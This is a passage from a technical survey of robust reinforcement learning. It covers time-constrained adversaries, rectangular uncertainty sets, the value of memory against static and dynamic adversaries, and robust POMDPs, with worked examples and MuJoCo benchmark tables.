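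$$J_1=\frac{9x}{1-0.9d},\qquad J_2=\frac{9(1-x)}{1+0.9d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad(1-0.9d)J_1+(1+0.9d)J_2=9.$$

The two weights are positive and add up to 2, so the smaller return is at most 4.5. An agent that also remembers its last action can play as in the original game, which guarantees a return of 8.55. The closest examples of the loss of convergence are the cycle of best responses in the original game and Perkins's Q-learning example, which has no adversary.

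### A bound that does not require seeing ψ

For agents that cannot see ψ, Zouitine and colleagues prove a different result, Theorem 6.2. Fix a policy π, and imagine freezing the environment at time $t$. Let $J^R(\pi,t)$ be the return of π in the most harmful frozen environment that the adversary could have reached by then. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. From one step to the next, the expected reward for any action changes by at most $L_r$, and the probabilities of the next states change by at most $L_P$, adding up the absolute changes. Then

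$$|J^R(\pi,t_0)-J^R(\pi,t_0+t)|\;\le\;t\left(\frac{\gamma L_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

A change in rewards can lower the reward by up to $L_r$ at every later step, which gives the second term. A change in transition probabilities also alters how often the policy visits each state, and these changes accumulate over time, so the first term has a square in its denominator.

With γ = 0.99, $L_P=0.001$ and $L_r=0$, the bound grows by 9.9 per step. Returns lie between 0 and 100, so from the eleventh step on the bound exceeds this range and is uninformative. A tighter proof could halve the constant, but this would only delay the problem until the twenty-first step.

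The bound is even weaker for simulated robots. MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in the experiments, is deterministic, so two slightly different masses generally lead to two slightly different next states, each with probability 1. The absolute differences in probability then add up to 2, however close the masses are. With $L_P=2$, the bound grows by 19,800 per step. A useful bound would have to depend on the distance between the next states.

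The theorem also holds the policy fixed, whereas learning changes it at every update, so it does not establish whether learning converges. Zouitine and colleagues still present it as the theoretical guarantee for their methods without ψ, though they acknowledge that the operator may have no fixed point in that case.

Zouitine and colleagues also argue that, under sa-rectangularity, a drift limit does not exclude solutions of the original robust problem, because some stationary adversary is optimal against a stationary agent. However, Grand-Clément proves that the worst case over time-varying transitions is attained at a stationary model in the sa-rectangular extension of the uncertainty set. For the pendulum, such a model may need a different mass in each position, and a slowly drifting mass cannot change fast enough to match it as the pole swings. Zouitine and colleagues' argument therefore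 does not cover the physical parameters for which they designed the TC-RMDP.

### Three agents and two training methods

The experiments compare three agents that differ in what they see:

- Oracle-TC sees the current state and ψ.
- Stacked-TC sees the current state, the previous state and the previous action.
- Vanilla TC sees only the current state.

The adversary always sees the state, the action and ψ. During training it moves after the action is chosen, whereas in the operator above it knows the policy but not the sampled action. The two setups are equivalent for the deterministic policies trained here, apart from exploration noise, because an adversary that knows the policy can predict the action.

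Stacked-TC relies on the last transition for information about ψ. A known push and the resulting change in speed, for instance, contain information about mass. In the won-or-lost game, the previous action is exactly the memory the agent needs. Real transitions can be less informative because friction, for example, matters little while a foot is in the air. Zouitine and colleagues accept that one transition may not be enough to estimate ψ perfectly.

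All three agents build on TD3, a standard algorithm in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and two others, the critics, estimate their value. TD3 uses the lower of the two estimates to avoid overestimation. Two existing methods add an adversary. In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), as Zouitine and colleagues describe it in *RRLS*, the adversary originally applied external forces, such as a push on the foot of a one-legged robot. In max–min TD3 (M2TD3), the critic also receives the parameter ψ. The adversary changes ψ to lower the critic's estimate $Q(s,a,\psi)$, and the agent changes its action to raise that estimate. The time-constrained versions, TC-RARL and TC-M2TD3, let the adversary move ψ by at most $L$ per step.

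The two vanilla agents therefore differ in whether the critic receives ψ. In vanilla TC-RARL, neither the actor nor the critic receives it, so the critic has to average over the parameter values in its data. In vanilla TC-M2TD3, the critic receives ψ but the actor does not. This critic can, in principle, evaluate a fixed policy, which is the setting Theorem 2.1 covers, although the theorem does not extend to neural networks.

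The tests use five of the six machines in *RRLS*: a four-legged Ant, a running HalfCheetah, a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each has three uncertain parameters, which Zouitine and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. The Hopper's are ground friction, torso mass and thigh mass. Each agent trains for five million steps, with ten random seeds and $L=0.001$. At that rate, ψ needs 1,000 steps, the length of an episode, to move one parameter across its full range.

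### Scores with drifting and fixed parameters

Zouitine and colleagues measure performance under drift by freezing each trained agent and training a new adversary against it for another five million steps, again with $L=0.001$. They measure performance with fixed parameters by dividing the range into a grid of 1,000 settings, running five episodes at each, and recording the lowest and average results.

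Scores are scaled so that plain TD3, trained at the default parameter values, gets 0 and ordinary M2TD3 gets 1, then averaged over the five tasks. Another comparison is domain randomisation, which trains on randomly drawn parameters and maximises the average return.

| Agent | Drifting, worst case | Fixed, worst case | Fixed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle TC-M2TD3 | 3.07 ± 0.81 | 0.39 ± 0.97 | 3.12 ± 0.45 |
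| Stacked TC-M2TD3 | 2.10 ± 0.55 | 0.58 ± 0.85 | 2.23 ± 0.63 |
| Vanilla TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 ± 0.40 | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.91 ± 0.73 |
| Oracle TC-RARL | 2.54 ± 0.74 | 0.86 ± 0.50 | 2.66 ± 0.77 |
| Stacked TC-RARL | 1.78 ± 0.27 | 0.92 ± 0.84 | 1.81 ± 0.73 |
| Vanilla TC-RARL | 1.46 ± 0.60 | 0.92 ± 1.29 | 1.53 ± 0.64 |
| M2TD3, ψ visible | 1.39 ± 0.31 | 1.31 ± 1.01 | 1.40 ± 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.58 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
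| RARL | −0.08 ± 0.37 | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |

The spreads are averages of the standard deviations on the five tasks, so they show how much a single run typically varies. A mean over ten runs varies about a third as much. The difference between 3.07 and 2.90 is small relative to that variation, while Stacked TC-M2TD3's lower score under drift is harder to attribute to chance.

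Under drift, limiting the adversary mattered more than observing ψ. Vanilla TC-M2TD3, which did not observe ψ, scored 2.90, more than twice the 1.39 of an M2TD3 agent that observed ψ but trained against an adversary that could change ψ abruptly. This fits the claim that an unrestricted adversary makes agents too cautious, but the implementations also differed. Zouitine and colleagues ran the official M2TD3 code for the baselines. For their own agents, they wrote a simplified version that replaces M2TD3's several candidate parameters with one adversary network. The scores do not separate the effect of the drift limit from the effect of this change.

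The advantage over domain randomisation also depends on the training method. Vanilla TC-RARL scored 1.46, almost the same as domain randomisation's 1.47. On the Ant, domain randomisation scored 1.58, higher than all four time-constrained agents without direct access to ψ.

The drifting test was much milder than the fixed worst case. All three TC-M2TD3 agents scored almost the same under drift as they did on average over fixed settings. On the Ant, for example, vanilla TC-M2TD3 earned an unscaled reward of 7,181 under drift, 7,367 on average over the grid, and −271 at the worst grid point. An adversary that could choose where ψ starts could have started at that worst point and stayed there. The starting values were probably spread across the range instead, as they were in the paper's other tests with scripted parameter changes, which would explain the milder result. From a random start, an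 adversary that moves 0.001 per step may reach the harmful settings late in the episode or not at all.

M2TD3 scored 5,577 on average on the Ant and 2,323 at the worst grid point, so the time-constrained agents did better at typical settings but nearly failed at the hardest one. On the HalfCheetah they did better on both measures, with vanilla TC-M2TD3 scoring 3,287 at the worst point, against 2,032 for M2TD3.

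In the tests with scripted changes, ψ could move by up to 0.1 per step when it followed a random path, a hundred times the training limit. On the HalfCheetah, vanilla TC-M2TD3 scored 7,530 against this random path, Stacked TC-M2TD3 7,400, domain randomisation 6,048 and M2TD3 4,180. The agents coped with faster changes than they had trained on, but these changes were not a worst case because they did not respond to the agent.

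### Why the agent that sees ψ does not always win

If policies were computed exactly, an agent that sees ψ would do at least as well in the drifting test as one that doesn't, because it could always ignore ψ. At fixed settings, guarding against drift that doesn't occur might lower its score, but with $L=0.001$ the loss should be small. Yet Oracle TC-M2TD3 had the lowest worst-case score of its group at fixed settings, 0.39 against 1.02 for the vanilla agent.

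The scale partly explains this. Its unit on each task is the difference between TD3 and M2TD3, so a modest gain becomes a large score where that difference is small. On the humanoid, the unscaled drifting scores are 104,877 for TD3 and 102,839 for M2TD3, with standard deviations above 12,000. M2TD3 is therefore below TD3, which contradicts its scaled score of 1. Without the humanoid, the average drifting scores are 3.41 for Oracle, 2.98 for Stacked and 2.62 for vanilla TC-M2TD3. This order matches the amount of information each method receives, although the Hopper has a large influence on it. Oracle is last in the fixed worst-case scores without the humanoid, with 0.69 compared with 0.93 for Stacked and 0.98 for vanilla TC-M2TD3.

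On the Ant, the cause must mostly be a failure to learn. M2TD3 earned 2,323 at its worst grid point without seeing ψ, so some policy earns about that much or more at every grid point. Oracle TC-M2TD3 could have learned to act the same way, but it earned only 121 at its worst point.

Zouitine and colleagues do not test why, so these explanations are conjecture. An agent that sees ψ must learn how to act for many combinations of state and parameter, and its training may have included extreme values of ψ too rarely. An agent without ψ uses one policy for all values of ψ, so what it learns at common settings carries over to rare ones. Stacked-TC may have a different problem on the humanoid, where it scored −1.42 under drift with M2TD3. The humanoid's state has 376 numbers and its action has 17, so stacking raises the number of inputs from 376 to 769, while the hidden layers stay the same size.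 On the Hopper, stacking gives only 25 inputs, and Stacked TC-M2TD3 scored 6.51. However, the RARL version of Stacked-TC scored 1.39 on the humanoid, so input size cannot be the whole explanation.

The critics may explain why the vanilla agent does surprisingly well with M2TD3, where every critic receives ψ and the vanilla agent almost matches Oracle. The vanilla critic in RARL does not receive ψ, and the scores under drift are 2.54 for Oracle, 1.78 for Stacked and 1.46 for vanilla. Adding ψ to the critic of vanilla TC-RARL, with nothing else changed, would test this explanation directly.

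Adversarial training can also have problems when both players see the full state. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such problems in RARL. The adversary often pushes the robot into states from which it cannot recover, and the agent learns little there. The perturbations also make the two critics disagree, so taking the lower estimate produces values that are systematically too low. Wu and colleagues weaken the adversary when the robot is close to falling, and penalise disagreement between the critics.

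In the 2024 NeurIPS version, Zouitine and colleagues kept the theorems and scores and added a rule of thumb for choosing $L$. One limitation they list is that training requires knowing ψ, even for the agents that never see it. A simulator provides these parameters, but training on a physical robot would require a way to measure them.

### Disturbances to sensors and motors

A limit on change from one step to the next can also apply to what the agent observes or does. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study an attacker that adds an error $p_t$ to the agent's observation or action, subject to

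$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

The errors the attacker can add next depend on the last one, which the agent does not observe, so the paper treats the problem as a partially observable zero-sum game. It gives the example of wind, where a gust from one direction rarely reverses a moment later. The paper usually sets $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$.

GRAD, the method Liang and colleagues use, keeps a growing collection of policies for each player. It computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to these collections, trains a new policy for each player against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds the new policies to the collections and repeats. Training against a mixture prevents the simple cycle of best responses. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium when the game has a finite length and a fixed number of discrete actions.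 Their robots have continuous actions, so the proof does not cover their experiments.

The quality of an equilibrium is also limited by the policies in the collections. In the two-environment game with ψ fixed, collections of policies without memory could guarantee only 5 of the possible 9.5. GRAD's convergence proof does not remove the need for memory.

Liang and colleagues used the same five MuJoCo machines and trained new attackers against each finished agent. Under attacks on observations with limited change, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. On the humanoid, GRAD led under attacks on actions by 17% without the limit on change and by 40% with it.

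One of their results shows how difficult it is to measure a worst case. Against WocaR-PPO, an earlier robust method, attackers with $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ did more harm than attackers with looser limits. But a looser limit permits every attack that a tighter one does, so the most harmful attack under the looser limit must be at least as harmful, and training had failed to find it. Liang and colleagues suggest that strong attacks are easier to find when there are fewer options. The scores above for drifting parameters may have the same problem. Zouitine and colleagues checked that the agents' rewards levelled off as the adversaries trained, but the adversaries could still have missed a more harmful drift. A score against a trained adversary can therefore overstate an agent's worst-case performance.

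In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) study agents that must keep a safety cost below a threshold while an attacker distorts their observations, again with a limit on how fast the distortion changes. They estimate a fixed policy's highest possible cost with a Bellman operator instead of training an attacker. At each next state, the operator uses the most costly action that any distortion of size at most ε could cause. Xu and colleagues prove that this operator is a contraction. But the distortions allowed at one step do not depend on the previous one, so the update does not enforce the limit on change. The operator therefore converges to the cost of facing a less restricted attacker, much as minimising over all of Ψ would in a TC-RMDP.

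## A visible state and a fixed, unknown transition model

If the drift limit in a TC-RMDP is zero, the adversary picks the environment once and cannot change it. A warehouse manager who estimates demand from old sales records is in roughly this situation. The manager can count the stock every morning, so the state is visible. The true demand probabilities may well be stable, but the manager knows them only approximately.

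The robust Bellman operator assumes a stronger adversary, who may pick a new model each time the agent visits a state. Whether the difference matters depends on the shape of the uncertainty set and on what the agent remembers.

### Static and dynamic adversaries against a stationary agent

Suppose the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, and write $\mathcal P(s,a)$ for the permitted distributions over next states at each state–action pair. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value against static and dynamic adversaries. (Later authors cite the result as Lemma 3.3 of the version published in 2005.)

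The static adversary cannot do more harm, because the dynamic one can always copy it. To see that it does no less, take a stationary policy that plays $d(s)$ in state $s$, and let $V$ be its value against the dynamic adversary. Then

$$V(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,d(s))}\mathbb E_p\big[r(s,d(s),s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Let $\bar p_s$ be a distribution that attains this minimum. (If none does, one that comes arbitrarily close will serve.) On the tenth visit to $s$ the agent behaves exactly as it did on the first, and the adversary has the same options, so $\bar p_s$ is still the most harmful choice. Now let the adversary use $\bar p_s$ forever, and call the resulting value $\bar V$. It satisfies the same equation with $\bar p_s$ in place of the minimum, and subtracting the two gives

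$$\bar V(s)-V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\bar p_s}\big[\bar V(s')-V(s')\big].$$

The largest gap between $\bar V$ and $V$ is therefore at most γ times itself, so it is zero.

The argument requires a stationary agent, because otherwise later visits to a state would differ from earlier ones. It also requires rectangularity, so that the separate choices $\bar p_s$ together form one permitted model. The sets do not need to be convex. The state must be visible, however. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the equality can fail when the state is hidden.

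An agent with memory could try to learn the fixed model, but Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that memory does not raise the guaranteed worst-case value on sa-rectangular sets. Let $u^*$ be the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator. For every pair $(s,a)$, the adversary can choose the next-state distribution with the lowest expected $u^*$, and a single permitted model contains all these choices. Even an agent that knew this model would earn only $u^*$, so an agent that has to learn it cannot earn more. Iyengar is therefore wrong, for worst-case value on these sets, to remark that stationary play is not optimal against a static adversary and that the best policy is instead a "universal" one, a term from Thomas Cover's work on investment.

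Memory can still help when the true model is milder than the worst one. Iyengar's remark makes sense for that different aim, because Cover's universal portfolios are designed to do nearly as well as the best fixed portfolio chosen with hindsight, whatever the market does.

The static and dynamic values can also match because both are very low. In the two-environment game, an sa-rectangular set that contains both environments must also contain one in which neither L nor R ever gives a reward. The agent can then guarantee only 0 against either adversary, although it could get 9.5 when exactly one action gave a reward.

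### Which combinations of memory satisfy the robust Bellman equation

Wang and colleagues ask more generally when the solution $u^*$ of the robust Bellman equation equals the value the agent can guarantee. They give each player one of three kinds of memory: the full history, the current state and the time step, or the current state alone. This makes nine pairings for each type of uncertainty set.

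| Uncertainty set and agent | Pairings in which the equation is correct | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular, any agent | 9 of 9 | none |
| s-rectangular and convex, agent may randomise | 9 of 9 | none |
| s-rectangular but not convex, agent may randomise | 7 of 9 | agent with full history, or with state and time, against a stationary adversary |
| s-rectangular, agent may not randomise | 6 of 9 | the same two, and an agent with full history against an adversary with state and time |

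The equation can fail on these sets only when the agent remembers more than the adversary. Wang and colleagues first show that the agent can guarantee at least $u^*$ in all nine pairings, and exactly $u^*$ when both players have the same kind of memory. Giving the adversary more memory cannot raise the guarantee, so it stays at $u^*$. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) extends the result for all nine pairings to continuous states for adversaries that see the current action.

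The main counterexample has three states. In state I, the agent has two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward −1, and both of these states lead back to I. The adversary chooses at the start which action leads to the good state. Only the transitions out of I are uncertain, so the set of possible transition models is s-rectangular, but it contains only two models and no mixtures of them.

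This is the two-environment game with its rewards turned into states. The robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0 at I, because it treats every visit as the first, and on a first visit the agent can do no better than toss a coin. With the policy that was worth 9.5 in the earlier game, the agent's first payoff is 0 on average and every later one is 1, so its return is

$$\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\gamma^7+\dots=\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2},$$

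or about 3.84 when γ = 0.9. As in the earlier game, memory would gain nothing if the adversary could also choose an even blend of the two models, and the equation would then be correct.

Sometimes the agent only needs to remember how many steps have passed. In another of their examples, with γ = 0.8, the agent starts in state I, state B is worth 3, and state C is worth nothing. Under model 1, the first action leaves the agent in I, and the second leads to B half the time and otherwise leaves it in I. Under model 2, the first action leads to B or C with equal probability, and the second leads to C half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in I. The robust Bellman equation gives I a value of 1, but the agent can guarantee 1.2 by playing the first action at the start and the second from then on. If it is still in I after one step, model 1 must hold, and the second action is the right one.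 The agent doesn't have to remember its first action, because the schedule fixes that action in advance.

The last row of the table covers agents that are not allowed to randomise. Memory can help them even when the set is convex, because they can use the outcome of an earlier chance event in place of their own randomisation. In Wang and colleagues' example, a random transition first takes the agent to one of two states, and the agent's later actions depend on which state it reached.

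For a static adversary with a non-convex set, Wang and colleagues also propose a policy that uses its history. It first tries every action in every state, then estimates the model and acts optimally for the estimate. If the agent can get from any state to any other under every permitted model, the policy's shortfall per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For a fixed γ, the agent may still lose a lot of reward during the initial period.

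### One parameter behind several states

All of these results assume some form of rectangularity. When one parameter governs several states, memory can help even if the uncertainty set is convex, as a small betting game shows.

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability $p$, which the adversary fixes anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent watches one toss and then bets on heads or tails. It wins 1 if the side it chose comes up at least once in the next two tosses. The visible state includes the stage of the game and the bet, but no longer includes the first toss when the agent bets.

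A stationary agent that always bets on heads can guarantee nothing, since $p$ may be 0. If it picks a side by tossing a fair coin of its own, it wins with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-p^2\big]=\tfrac12+p(1-p),$$

which is at least ½. No other stationary policy guarantees as much, because bets on heads always lose at $p=0$ and bets on tails always lose at $p=1$. An agent that remembers the first toss can bet on the side it saw. It then wins with probability

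$$p\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]+(1-p)\big[1-p^2\big]=1-p(1-p),$$

which is at least ¾. This is the best possible guarantee, because any bet wins with probability exactly ¾ when the coin is fair.

The robust Bellman equation gives 0 because it lets the adversary set $p=0$ after a bet on heads and $p=1$ after a bet on tails.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that for non-rectangular sets the optimal policy may have to randomise and use the history, because past transitions contain information about the model. In the coin game, an agent with memory can use the history instead of randomising, but an agent without memory must randomise. In the two-environment game, the policy with value 9.5 has to both randomise and use the history.

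Wiesemann and colleagues also proved that deciding whether the worst-case value falls below a given threshold is strongly NP-hard, even for a fixed stationary policy and a convex polyhedral uncertainty set. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute that value in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of digits required. If the polyhedron is rectangular, however, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

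Minimising the return can be hard even over a convex set of models, because the return is not a linear function of the model. In the coin game, a stationary agent that bets on heads with probability 0.6 wins with probability $0.4+1.2p-p^2$, which is 0.4 at $p=0$, rises to 0.76 at $p=0.6$ and falls to 0.6 at $p=1$. An adversary that starts at $p=0.8$ and moves downhill ends at $p=1$ and takes 0.6 as the worst case, although the true worst case is 0.4. Checking both ends is easy with one parameter, but with fifty parameters, each ranging over an interval, there are about $10^{15}$ corners to check.

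### Is the rectangular adversary too strong?

Researchers disagree about whether to accept rectangular sets anyway. Much of the case for them is computational. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, robust value iteration needed about 152 rounds, as many as ordinary value iteration, and took less than twice as long, though at 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long. In simulated stopping problems, a robust policy built for 95% confidence earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the estimated model, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. But Iyengar computed this worst case with the same rectangular sets used to optimise the robust policy, so the comparison does not show how much the policy protects against an adversary who must keep one model.

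Rectangular sets also protect the agent if the environment does change. Iyengar compares road traffic with data networks. A driver takes so long to return to a junction that delays may have shifted, so a dynamic adversary is a reasonable model. Data packets return to a node so quickly that the delays are probably still the same. Wang and colleagues add that hidden variables can make an environment's transitions appear to the agent to depend on the past. An adversary with memory covers that case, unlike a fixed transition model.

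The objection is that a rectangular adversary can combine conditions that never occur together. Iyengar's appendix gives an example based on Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 regardless of the proportion. But a rectangular adversary can choose a different proportion for each stage. It can assume no blue balls in the first stage, so the ball is "not green" with probability 1/3, and 60 blue balls in the second, so a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. A bet on red then appears to win with probability 1/9.

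Statistical estimates raise a similar problem. Wiesemann and colleagues build the uncertainty set from observed transitions so that it contains the true model with a chosen probability. The policy then performs at least as well as its computed worst case with that same confidence. With plentiful data, the smallest such sets are ellipsoids, which are generally not rectangular. Suppose a model has 100 unknown parameters whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. A box that contains the true parameters with 95% probability must allow each estimate to be off by about 3.5 standard errors, and the adversary may move all 100 parameters that far at once. The corresponding ellipsoid limits the sum of the squared errors, so an adversary that moves every parameter equally can move each by only 1.1 standard errors. It can move one parameter much further only by moving the others less.

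Two papers choose different uncertainty sets for inventory control. Wang and colleagues argue against sa-rectangular sets, which let the adversary make demand low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. They recommend an s-rectangular set, in which demand may depend on the stock but not on the order. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, use an sa-rectangular set and describe the resulting set of transition models as conservative. This choice lets them prove how many training episodes are enough to learn a nearly optimal robust ordering policy.

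Restricting the agent to stationary policies solves only part of the problem with rectangularity. Iyengar suggests that it solves the whole problem, since static and dynamic adversaries are then equally harmful. His lemma shows that the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice over time, but the adversary can still make unrelated choices at different states. In the urn example no state ever recurs, so the adversary never gets to change its choice at a state, and the rectangular value is still wrong. In the coin game, the best stationary policy guarantees ½, but the rectangular calculation gives 0.

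The critics are therefore right about problems in which a few physical or economic quantities drive many transitions. The rectangular lower bound may be close to the true guarantee if errors at different states are unrelated, but when they are related, the bound alone does not show how much the agent loses.

### Policy gradients without rectangularity

Policy-gradient methods start with some policy and repeatedly adjust its action probabilities in the direction that most improves the return, without relying on a Bellman equation for the optimal value. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, apply these methods to robust MDPs whose transition probabilities depend linearly, up to a constant, on a parameter from a convex set. The coin game fits this description, with $p$ as the parameter.

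Li and colleagues' method alternates between a "critic", which looks for the model most harmful to the current policy, and an "actor", which improves the policy a little against that model. An earlier gradient method for general sets assumed that an oracle would supply the most harmful model, as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also points out. Li and colleagues provide two algorithms to search for it.

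One algorithm follows the gradient of the return with respect to the model's parameters and adds random noise at every step. In the coin game, the noise means the search can leave $p=1$ and find the worse outcome at $p=0$. Li and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds the global worst case, but they describe it as inefficient. The other algorithm uses no noise and is efficient, but only approximate. Its error bound grows with a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular. If the set is rectangular, it reaches any accuracy $\epsilon$ in a number of iterations proportional to $S^2/\epsilon^2$, where $S$ is the number of states.

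Li and colleagues prove that the whole method produces a policy within ε of the best worst-case value after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of iterations by 16. This is consistent with the hardness result because in each iteration the critic must solve the NP-hard problem of finding the worst model, which may take a long time even if the number of iterations is modest.

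The guarantee covers only stationary policies. In the coin game, the best policy the method could find is worth ½, although an agent that remembers one toss can guarantee ¾. Since the method does not need rectangularity, a designer could add the first toss to the state and keep the same $p$ for every toss. The policy worth ¾ would then be stationary, so the method could find it. In longer problems, however, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of past observations included, and the critic has to search for the worst model in the larger problem.

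## Robust POMDPs: when nature chooses and what it has seen

A delivery drone may have only noisy estimates of its position, and its designers may know only a range for the probability that it drifts off course. Its planning problem is then a robust POMDP, a POMDP whose probabilities may lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. The literature usually calls the adversary that chooses these probabilities "nature".

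Bovy and colleagues show that static and dynamic uncertainty can give different values when the state is hidden, even on sa-rectangular sets. The definition of a robust POMDP must therefore specify when nature's choices become final and what nature has seen when it makes them.

### Stickiness and order of play

Stickiness determines when nature's choice becomes final. For each unknown quantity $v$, such as a drift probability, a function $\mathrm{stick}(v,z,a)$ equals 0 or 1, where $z$ is what nature observes and $a$ is the agent's action. If it equals 1, the value nature gives $v$ at that step holds for the rest of the game. If it equals 0, nature may choose a new value later. Uncertainty is static if the function is always 1 and dynamic if it is always 0.

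Bovy and colleagues illustrate this with the drone. A dented blade causes drift with an unknown but constant probability, so the uncertainty is static. Wind also causes drift, but it keeps changing, so the uncertainty is dynamic. Partial stickiness covers cases in between. Suppose a city is at first trying out different placements for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones. The probability of detection can change until nature observes the drone in such a zone, after which it stays fixed.

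Stickiness is all or nothing, so it can't express the drift limit of a TC-RMDP.

The order of play determines whether nature sees the agent's current action before choosing. If both choose at the same time, the game is equivalent to one in which nature moves first, because the agent never directly observes nature's choice.

### Turning a robust POMDP into a game

Once the designer has specified stickiness and order of play, Bovy and colleagues can turn any robust POMDP into a partially observable Markov game. The state of the game is a pair $(s,f)$, where $s$ is the original state and $f$, which starts empty, lists the values nature has already fixed. If nature moves second, each round has three steps.

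1. The agent receives its observation of $s$, picks an action $a$ and earns the reward.
2. Nature, which now sees $a$, picks a value for every unknown. Its choice must agree with $f$.
3. These values determine the probabilities of the next state $s'$. The game moves to $s'$ and adds to $f$ any values that stick.

After one round, $f$ is complete for the dented blade, but it stays empty for the wind. If nature moves first, the state must also store nature's latest choice until the agent has acted. The agent sees neither $f$ nor this stored choice. Nature may also observe $s$ only partially, so these games need not be one-sided.

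Every policy in the robust POMDP corresponds to exactly one policy in the game, and corresponding pairs of policies have the same return. This holds for games with a fixed number of steps and for discounted games that never end.

The size of the game depends heavily on stickiness. If nature moves second, a dynamic model with 50 states and 4 actions becomes a game with 50 + 200 = 250 states. With static uncertainty over a continuous range, the game has infinitely many states, because each possible first choice by nature leads to a separate copy of everything that follows.

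### How memory separates static from dynamic uncertainty

One of Bovy and colleagues' counterexamples is small enough to solve by hand. A light shows red or blue with equal probability. After red, the agent enters room P with probability 0.9 and room Q with probability 0.1. After blue, it always enters room Q. The rooms look the same. The agent then leaves the room and chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, without knowing which payoffs apply:

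- From room P, $a$ pays 200 with probability $p$. Otherwise $b$ pays 100.
- From room Q, $b$ pays 200 with probability $q$. Otherwise $a$ pays 100.

The other action always pays nothing. Nature picks $p$ and $q$ separately, each between 0.1 and 0.9, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

Let $x$ be the probability that the agent plays $a$ after red, and $y$ the probability that it plays $a$ after blue. The expected return is the sum of

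$$\text{red: } 45-40x+45(3x-1)\,p+5(2-3x)\,q,\qquad \text{blue: } 50y+50(2-3y)\,q.$$

Suppose the uncertainty is static, so the same $q$ applies after either colour. The agent can set $x=\tfrac13$, which removes $p$ and leaves $31\tfrac23+5q$ after red. It can then set $y=\tfrac7{10}$, which gives $35-5q$ after blue. The $q$ terms cancel, so the agent earns $66\tfrac23$ whatever nature does. This is the best possible guarantee, because every policy earns $66\tfrac23$ when $p=q=\tfrac13$.

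If the uncertainty is dynamic, nature can choose $q$ after seeing the light, with a different value for each colour. Against the policy above, it sets $q=0.1$ after red and $q=0.9$ after blue, which reduces the return to $62\tfrac23$. The agent does better with $y=\tfrac23$, which makes $q$ irrelevant after blue. It earns $33\tfrac13$ from blue and at least $32\tfrac16$ from red, for a guaranteed total of $65\tfrac12$. No policy earns more than this if nature sets $q=0.1$ and $p=\tfrac{83}{270}$ after red, and $q=\tfrac13$ after blue.

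The difference arises because the agent remembers the colour. An agent that forgets it must set $x=y$. The coefficients of $q$ after red and after blue are then $5(2-3x)$ and $50(2-3x)$, which always have the same sign, so the same $q$ is best for nature in both cases and nature gains nothing from choosing again. The best such agent plays $a$ with probability $\tfrac23$ and guarantees $56\tfrac16$ against either kind of nature.

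The proof for visible states required the agent to behave the same way on every visit to a state. With hidden states, the agent can reach the same room after different observations and act differently afterwards. Nature can exploit this if it has seen those observations too. In this game nature, like the agent, sees only the light, and it doesn't need to know which room the agent is in.

Partial stickiness can give the agent a guarantee between those under static and dynamic uncertainty. Bovy and colleagues show this by extending the game so that an unknown can affect two transitions in a row. Under their partial stickiness rule, the unknown's value sticks once nature's observations indicate that it might have affected a transition. The agent can guarantee about 74.03 under static uncertainty, 71.90 under this rule and 70.85 under dynamic uncertainty.

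A dynamic adversary does more harm but can be easier to analyse. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start from a finished policy and ask how far the observation probabilities could deviate from the model before the policy's value fell below a threshold. The policy is a finite-state controller, with a fixed, finite number of memory states. They prove that a dynamic adversary needs to track only the state, the action and the controller's current memory state, instead of the whole history. The colour of the light plays this role in the game above.

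A larger permitted deviation can only lower the worst-case value, so their algorithm can search for the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. It runs in polynomial time in the dynamic case. In the static case, where the same deviation must apply at every memory state, the known bound on the running time is exponential. In experiments, versions that approximate the value handled problems with tens of thousands of states.

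### The value of seeing the agent's action

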